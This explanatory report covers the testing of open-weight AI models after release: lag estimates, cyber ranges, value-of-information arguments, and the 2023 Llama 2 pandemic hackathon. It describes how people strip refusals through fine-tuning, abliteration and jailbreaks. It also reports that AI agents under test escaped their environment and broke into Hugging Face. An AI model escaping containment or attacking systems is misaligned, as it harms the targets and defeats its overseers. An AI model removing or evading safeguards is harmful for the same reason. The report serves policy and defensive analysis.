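# Testing open-weight AI models after release: what the results say about later models

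## What it means to release a model's weights, and what a later test measures

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on a very large body of text. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models, keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a service, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). This lets the developer monitor, restrict or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

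Post-release evaluation means testing a model's abilities, or its safeguards (the measures meant to stop misuse), once the weights are public. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a research unit of the standards agency NIST, does most of this work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed CAISI from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the federal government's adoption of the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI". After that change, the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its evaluations up to September 2026 carry the older name.

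Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to AISI's *About* page. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and renamed it in February 2025 (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025).

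Companies also test one another's models. A month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a direct competitor, reported tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer releases a model's weights by posting the files on a web page. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A copy takes up at least 217 gigabytes, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the hardware hurdle "brutal". Self-hosting (running one's own copy of) a model this large tends to require data-centre chips. Cloud companies also host open-weight models and sell access to them, so users without special hardware can still use a copy that the original developer does not control.

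Releasing a model's weights has advantages. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that self-hosted models send no data back to the provider, that users can adapt them to particular tasks, and that no provider can alter or retire a model that someone has built a product on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs the weights.

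But if a developer cannot retire the copies of a model that others hold, it also cannot recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

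After releasing a model's weights, a developer can take the files down, which slows their spread, and release a safer replacement, which may draw users away from the old version. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends both measures, but neither changes the copies that people already have.

### Which safeguards survive publication

Most of what a closed developer does against misuse depends on controlling access. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and patch a weakness soon after someone finds it. The developer can do none of this for a copy that someone else hosts. It may publish a filter alongside the weights, and UK AISI considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone running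 the model can leave the filter out.

Trained refusals survive release because they are part of the weights. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will decline them too. But its new owner can remove the refusals, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Another method is abliteration, which means editing the weights directly to suppress whatever inside the model produces refusals. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but UK AISI reports that people can undo the current methods based on fine-tuning in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

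Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks like a sturdier protection, because the model never learns it and a tamperer has less to bring out. UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss did not work, and that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking while keeping the knowledge that defenders need. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to make tampering harder.

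### The released model, its derivatives and its successors

A test result can bear on three different things, and much of the disagreement over these evaluations comes from running them together.

The released model is the exact set of files that the developer published. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks is about the released model, because CAISI tested the files that Z.ai released in June 2026.

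A derivative is a model that someone other than the original developer makes from released weights. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A successor is a later release by the same developer or a rival, whether or not it reuses the earlier weights. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a successor to the company's GLM-5.2. So is Kimi K3, which its rival Moonshot AI released in July.

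A finding about a released model applies differently to its derivatives and its successors. Whoever makes a derivative starts with every ability the released model has, so if a test finds a dangerous ability in GLM-5.2, the finding covers its derivatives as well. The same isn't true of refusals, since removing them may be the purpose of the derivative. For successors, a result from June is evidence about a model released in August only if there is some reason to expect the trend to continue. If there is, the result can serve as a leading indicator, a measurement taken now that signals a risk expected from later models.

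Developers train models in two phases. The first is a very large run over trillions of tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one), which produces the base model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that a model picks up most of its core knowledge in this phase. The second phase, post-training, shapes the model's skills and behaviour, including its refusals.

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model of about 700 billion parameters and that Z.ai attributes all of the later model's gains to post-training. A test of one released version therefore does not show the most that further training could get out of the same base. GLM-5.3 counts as a successor because Z.ai made it, but an outsider with the weights could also attempt such training to make a derivative, given enough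 data, skill and computing power.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it, while a safeguard test measures how easily a user can get harmful help from it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains both, and the differences between their set-ups are easy to miss.

To measure capability in cyber offence, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers gave the model a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then allowed it up to 300 messages to write the most powerful attack it could. The score is the share of 16 possible achievements that the model reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. To test safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose and counted how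 often the model complied. It then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and reported the one that worked best on each model.

CAISI ran the closed comparison models with their outer filters off in the capability tests and on, as the public gets them, in the safeguard tests. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters throughout, because a self-hosting user would have none. CAISI did not test any copy whose refusals someone had removed, so its safeguard results describe how the released model responds to clever prompting. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easy misuse is. Testers have to build the most harmful modified version themselves to learn what it can do, and UK AISI wants auditors to do this by fine-tuning the model for harm and then measuring its capabilities.

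Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Measuring it requires comparing the released model with other models, or with a search engine and a textbook, so a high capability score alone is not enough.

Testing a closed model at full strength requires the developer's help. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI says they take part voluntarily. Testing an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's agreement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not refuse or monitor the tests. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. The remaining obstacle is equipment, and NIST has sought companies that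 could host open-weight models for these evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*.

### Elicitation, cyber ranges and lag

A model's score depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out its full ability through prompts, software tools and computing budget. Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and without it GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on CAISI's mathematics tests. CAISI also allowed about 500,000 tokens (by a weighted count) for each problem in one set of programming tasks, and it thinks its limits partly explain why its scores on that set tend to be lower than other people's. UK AISI made no special elicitation effort in its comparison of open and closed models and says that the comparison probably underestimates the open ones slightly.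 A low score may therefore reflect the tester as much as the model, and people who hold the weights can keep improving their prompts and tools for years.

Many of the most important results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers measure how well a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Unlike the institute's narrow tasks, which each test a single skill such as reverse engineering, ranges require the model to plan and keep going over a long sequence. But they are easier than real, well-defended networks. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), nobody defends "The Last Ones", setting off an alarm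 carries no penalty, and its builders deliberately included a route to the end.

Lag is the number of months between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests. UK AISI finds it by matching models with similar scores and counting the months between their release dates. CAISI first combines many benchmarks into one number with item response theory, a method from the marking of school exams. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

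P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fits these values to all the results at once, then plots ability against release date on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

The same model can have different lags on different measures. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on the cyber ranges, while CAISI put it about six months behind in overall ability. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its lag figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. This seriously limits the use of lag as a forecast,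 because a sudden jump is what defenders would most want to predict.

### When the service comes first and the weights follow

Whether a model is closed or open often depends on the date. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights on August 28. It had said it needed the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen quoted an analyst who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

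UK AISI and Casper and colleagues both recommend this kind of staged release. Until the developer releases the weights, the model is effectively closed, and the developer can monitor how people use it, fix problems, or decide to keep the weights private. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, which it could enforce on its own service but not on downloaded copies.

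Testers can use the interval too, though with more difficulty. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the weights were due. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Testing a model through its developer's service can also give different results from testing the downloaded files, and CAISI expects this difference to matter most for tests of safeguards.

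## Is a test after release too late? The arguments

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. Anyone could download the weights in the meantime. People have removed the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. A reader might fairly ask what CAISI's report could still change.

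### The case for testing first

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels. If a release can't be undone, evidence is most useful just before it. They warn that without tests in advance, "we may only realise we've crossed a dangerous threshold" after people have misused a model.

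Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would first set thresholds for particular threats. Developers could keep publishing models below the thresholds, which would probably be most of them. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific uses, the developer would offer downloads only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. The developer could also let researchers use the model in a closed environment without giving them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any safe tier. They don't ask developers to withdraw existing models, many of which they think may be low-risk.

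Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in July 2026. He opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He concedes that this would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so much of the proposal depends on China's participation. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest.

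*Guardrails Under Test* calls for safety benchmarks before release, including tests of how well a model resists abliteration, because governments have no "control lever" over published weights. If a government is worried about a closed model, the company can withdraw access, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.

Few people on this side think testing should stop at release. Stephen Casper, the first author of the paper on open technical problems, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a realistic risk assessment requires testers to tamper with the weights before the developer publishes them. But he also wants researchers to track models afterwards, to find out who modified which model, how they did it, and what people use it for.

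### What a late result can still tell people

UK AISI has a different reason for testing released models. Closed models usually reach a new ability before open-weight ones, and the lag gives defenders what the institute calls "preparation time" before anyone can use that ability without the safeguards. The lag changes, so someone must keep testing new open-weight models to know how much time defenders have. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, but 4 to 7 months for the leading ones in mid-2026. A company that had planned its security work around the older figure could have had two or three months less than it expected.

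Other estimates differ. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general benchmarks as of December 3, 2026. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

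AISI's tests also show what an attack might cost. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used a forecast of this kind in *The Defender's Window* on August 17, 2026. He wrote that recent open-weight models were only a few months behind in cyber ability and that the next one, due at the end of August, would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was referring to GLM-5.3. Brockman has a commercial interest because he recommends OpenAI's own security products, but most of his advice, such as clearing the backlog of known vulnerabilities, works with any capable tool.

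The cybersecurity writer Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. If he is right, holding back one model achieves little, because another developer will soon release a similar one. Defenders would then mainly need to know how soon, and testing released models is one of the few ways to estimate that.

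### Released models as a baseline

Tests of released models also provide a baseline for pre-release tests. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. To reach that conclusion, OpenAI had to measure the existing models, including open-weight ones. Anyone who wants to judge a new release by its marginal risk therefore needs results from tests of earlier models after their release.

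In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's comparison is "based on a moving target". To take an invented example, suppose each new model is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. If everyone agrees each time that 5% is too little to justify holding the model back, the danger will have grown by 63% after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

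One remedy is to add a baseline that does not depend on other models. Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the benchmark in *Guardrails Under Test*, compared models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. Of the 27 models it tested, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This result also weakens the common objection that everything a model can tell users is already on the internet.

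### Sceptics about scores, and about danger

Some people doubt that test scores are a good guide to harm. *Guardrails Under Test* discusses research arguing that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. It accepts most of this, but points out that an open-weight model without refusals, running on private hardware, fits that description very well.

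A test of the hardest attacks would miss a model's usefulness for ordinary crime, which needs much less ability. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models with safeguards. The hacker's own security was so poor that he edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. He said he had permission for the work, and the two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, which people can run locally, would now do just as well. The case is an argument for testing easier tasks too, and AISI's narrow cyber tasks do start at a level that a data analyst could manage.

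A low score can also reassure people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm about open-weight models "may exceed the threat". It notes that Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But using this result to argue against the alarm also means relying on a benchmark.

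Another group of sceptics thinks that open access helps defenders more than attackers. Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face's security team had to submit large amounts of real attack data to a model. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, says that the team first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs, without success. Fortune (2026) reports that an American model's guardrails hindered the analysis, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. In *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, the Chinese journalist 鲍 (Bao) summarises an article by Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and says that the model that worked was Nvidia's extension of GLM-5.2, a derivative for which the team could set its own rules.

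Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He thinks attackers move faster because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

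Delangue has many allies. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website that Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face also signed, argues that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while organising a defence would take years even in the best case.

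The July incident is good evidence that refusals can block legitimate defenders, but weaker evidence about the overall balance, since it concerns one company analysing one intrusion. Closed developers can also fix part of the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Almost everyone in this argument also has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open ones.

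### What a test is worth

Much of the dispute is about the value of information, an idea from decision theory. On this view a piece of information is worth as much as it improves the decisions that people make with it. A test is worth running if

p × G > C,

where *p* is the chance that the result changes some decision, *G* is the average gain when it does, and *C* is the cost of the test, including any harm from publishing the result. If the result bears on several decisions, their values add up: p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … > C.

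For recalling a released model, *G* might be enormous, but *p* is zero because nobody can do it. On that decision the people who say "too late" are right. Several others stay open:

- The developer still has to decide when to publish its next model, with what safeguards, and whether to publish the weights at all. Z.ai used its two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights to test the model with vetted security partners.
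- Defenders have to decide what to fix first. Brockman suggests starting with systems that face the internet, login systems and anything that holds sensitive data. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders more strictly, as Özcan and colleagues recommend.
- Governments decide which models their rules cover. The White House reportedly plans to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they reach the cyber ability of Mythos, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. Officials can't apply such a threshold unless somebody measures the models.
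- Users choose which model to run and how much to trust it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. That matters to a company that wants to connect a model to its email.
- Cloud companies choose which models to host and what filters to add. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for hardware at home, so many of its users will depend on a host.

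Capability tests can change these decisions more than jailbreak tests can, because they measure what criminals could do with the model. A high score for resisting jailbreaks gives defenders no reason to relax, since criminals who host their own copy can remove its refusals.

The same test can be worthless for one decision and valuable for another, as an example with invented numbers shows. An institute can test a released model for $1 million. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerously good at attacking hospital networks, and it expects the test to show reliably whether this is so. If the model is dangerous, recalling it would prevent $500 million of damage. But nobody can recall it, so the test is worth $0 for this decision, and the institute would waste its money if the test had no other use.

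The developer also plans to publish the weights of a successor in three months. If the test reveals a danger, there is a one-in-four chance that the developer delays the release until hospitals have patched their systems, which would prevent $60 million of damage. The chance that the test changes the decision is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the test is worth 0.05 × $60 million = $3 million, or three times its cost.

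The conclusion depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that the developer responds to alarming results. The test breaks even if the developer responds to one in twelve, and loses money at any lower rate. The second is that the successor has the same dangerous ability. If it did only one time in four, a delay would prevent $15 million of damage on average, and the test would be worth $750,000, less than it costs.

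Testing before the first release would have been far better. If the developer had the same one-in-four chance of acting on an alarm and keeping the weights private, the test would have been worth 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million. This supports Amodei, and Özcan and colleagues, on when to test when the tester can choose. But an outside institute often cannot, because the developer decides whether anyone else sees the weights before release.

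### Does publishing a result advertise the model?

One argument is that testers do harm by publishing their results. A government report that names the best open-weight model for hacking, and adds that the model never refused to write an exploit, could lead criminals to that model.

In most cases, criminals learn little new from an official report published three weeks after a model's release. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions public leaderboards that people update within hours of a release. Developers also advertise their scores, as Z.ai did when it announced that GLM-5.3 had the best result of any model on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Anyone looking for a model without refusals can search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", which Casper says brings up some 7,000 models. A hospital's security manager, who has no reason to follow leaderboards, may learn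 a good deal from the official report.

The objection is stronger when testers find something that the developer did not announce, such as an unexpected ability in biology or a prompt that reliably defeats the refusals. Testers can publish the score and withhold the prompt. Keeping the whole finding secret is harder to justify than it is for ordinary software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first, so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. The developer of a model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so secrecy helps only if it gives someone else time to prepare, such as the owners of software that the model can attack.

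Governments can also test models without publishing the results. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Classification keeps the results from attackers, but also from most of the companies that have to defend themselves. In the invented example, the test is worth $2 million more than it costs, so publication would have to cause more than $2 million of expected harm to outweigh the benefit. Even then, the institute could send the result privately to the developer and the hospitals.

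### What would prove each side wrong

The claim that a test after release is always too late would be wrong if a published result led someone to change a later decision and the change did enough good to justify the test. The forecasters would be wrong if years of testing never changed a decision. They would also be wrong if later models had dangerous abilities that earlier tests gave no hint of, or never developed the abilities those tests had led people to expect.

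It is hard to check whether a test after release influenced a later decision or gave a useful warning. A decision that follows a test may have another cause. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 about five weeks after CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, but the company gave the new model's own cyber abilities as its reason, so the delay is not evidence that CAISI's report had any effect. A useful warning can also look like a false alarm, because if hospitals patch their systems in time, the attacks fail and nobody hears about them. Comparing a forecast with the abilities that testers measure in the successor is therefore a better check than comparing it with the number of attacks that follow.

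Scepticism about benchmarks would be harder to defend if models with higher scores were used in more serious attacks, after adjusting for how many people use them. Delangue's view would be hard to sustain if attackers gained more than defenders from the same releases. Records of harm could eventually settle such questions, but at the current pace developers will have published several more generations of weights by then. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. That count can't show how many would have happened without AI, and *Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions "a lagging indicator" because they reflect what people did months or years earlier.

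## Llama 2 and the question of pandemic agents, 2023

Meta publicly released the weights of its Llama 2 language models in July 2023. It had offered an earlier model, LLaMA, only to researchers who accepted a licence, but the weights soon leaked. After the leak, two US senators wrote to Meta with their concerns, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Meta had trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but within days people were sharing copies that no longer refused them.

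In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...?* (October 2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues used Llama 2 to make a forecast about its successors. Several of them worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Their study was the first well-known one to test a released model mainly to warn about later models.

### A hackathon with two copies of one model

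The researchers invited 17 people to a hackathon and told them to pretend they wanted to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which scientists have reconstructed. The participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the family. One was the model as Meta released it. Gopal and colleagues call this version "Base", a confusing name because Meta had already post-trained it to refuse such requests. The other, "Spicy", was a derivative without the refusals. Participants had one to three hours, and the researchers then compared the chat logs with a checklist of the information a real attacker would need.

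The derivative cost about $200 to make. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 family would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, or about 30,000 times as much.

Meta's version of Llama 2 usually refused participants' requests, but the derivative gave some of them nearly all the key information. Nobody got everything they would have needed, though one person came very close. Llama 2 also made up facts and citations, which wasted a lot of participants' time. Gopal and colleagues withheld the full chat logs to avoid spreading dangerous information.

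They had also trained the derivative on scientific literature about viruses, expecting this to make it more informative, but it hardly helped. Meta's version provided about as much information when they used a jailbreak prompt to get past its refusals. So the useful information was probably already in Llama 2, and the $200 mostly paid for removing the refusals.

Gopal and colleagues conclude that current models have arguably not reached the point where unrestricted access does more harm than good, but that future models will. They expect that publishing the weights of more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents and other biological weapons.

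Gopal and colleagues also proposed that lawmakers hold developers who release weights liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever causes it, and require them to carry insurance. Premiums would rise with a model's biological abilities, which would give developers a reason to pay for good independent tests. European lawmakers were moving in the other direction, and the AI Act they were then negotiating ended up exempting open models from some of its obligations.

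### The missing control group

The hackathon compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it measured the effect of removing the refusals. No group worked on the same task with only the internet, so the researchers couldn't measure what the model itself adds.

The quantity they left unmeasured is the marginal risk. If p₁ is the chance of a successful attack once a model is public, p₀ the chance without it, and H the harm an attack would do, then

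marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H.

The hackathon provides evidence on only one part of p₁, the search for information, and does not estimate p₀, so its results can't show how much the model helped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six of 17 people find most of the information with the model. If six of another 17 would have found it with a search engine, the model has added nothing. If only one would have, the model has raised the success rate from 6% to 35%.

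Kapoor and colleagues based a framework on this idea and on how computer security specialists analyse threats. It has six steps: identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the defences that exist without them, give evidence of the marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They scored the hackathon study as clear on the threat, partly complete on existing defences, and lacking the other four steps. Among other things, the study did not examine how easily someone could jailbreak a closed model instead. If jailbreaking were easy, that would also reduce the marginal risk of publishing weights.

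Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies they scored to be incomplete, though they stress that an incomplete analysis may still be right. The exception, a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, had measured how rare such material was in online forums and traced most of it to one family of open image models. So marginal risk can be measured, at least for a harm that is already happening. Some of the 25 researchers had an interest in the question because they worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta.

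They also cite two studies from January 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, that did include internet-only groups. Neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. Information may not be the main obstacle if most would-be attackers would fail later, in the laboratory.

Another critic, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, was blunter. For the essay *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against powerful open models. Apart from statements by Anthropic that relied on unpublished data, 1a3orn found that the only evidence was one experiment "without a control group".

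### What the defenders said

Gopal and colleagues had expected part of this objection. They do not claim that Llama 2 gave people information they could not have found elsewhere. They argue that a model explains difficult material to non-experts in one place, which saves them from reading dozens of sources, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is plausible, since it is why most people use chatbots. But without a control group, the study could not show how much effort the model saved.

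In a public reply to critics, one co-author agreed that a Google-only group would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it. Without it, the study did not show that the open-weight models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The co-author still defended the forecast, and asked whether anyone confident that language models wouldn't help bioterrorists would also bet that these models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research in the next three to ten years.

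That question does not depend on the hackathon. After the co-author gave up the claim about current models, the forecast rested on the team's demonstration that refusals were easy to remove and on the general expectation that models would improve.

Jeff Kaufman, a colleague at SecureBio, had made nearly the same distinction within days of publication. Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, thought it was unclear which of two points the paper was meant to make. In his view, it showed "pretty well" that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, but not whether the models of the day already helped people to cause a pandemic. He asked for a follow-up that included a group without a language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%.

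### Refusals stayed removable

This half of the forecast has held up well. UK AISI's findings on tamper resistance show that refusals are still easy to remove three years later.

SecureBio now publishes a test of refusals, *BioTIER*, for which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 questions with help from specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology. They report that some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse benign science. An open-weight model's score on this test applies only until someone modifies the model.

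The phrase "no matter how robustly safeguarded" goes beyond the hackathon's evidence. Llama 2's safeguards were trained refusals, and the hackathon did not test whether filtering the training data would have reduced the information the derivative could provide.

Some developers of open-weight models still rely mostly on refusals. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the training data, but left filters for specific harms to future models.

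Like UK AISI, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends checking before release what a biological model can do after adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss in 2025.

### How much do later models help?

The hackathon could not predict this because it did not measure how much Llama 2 helped. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported better evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, with the control group that the 2023 study lacked.

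Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models were closed, but their safety classifiers were turned off, so they are a rough stand-in for an open-weight model run without filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

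The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, *P* = 0.759). The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete the core tasks, but so few people completed them that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

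Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work turned out to be much harder than they or the experts they consulted expected. Success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

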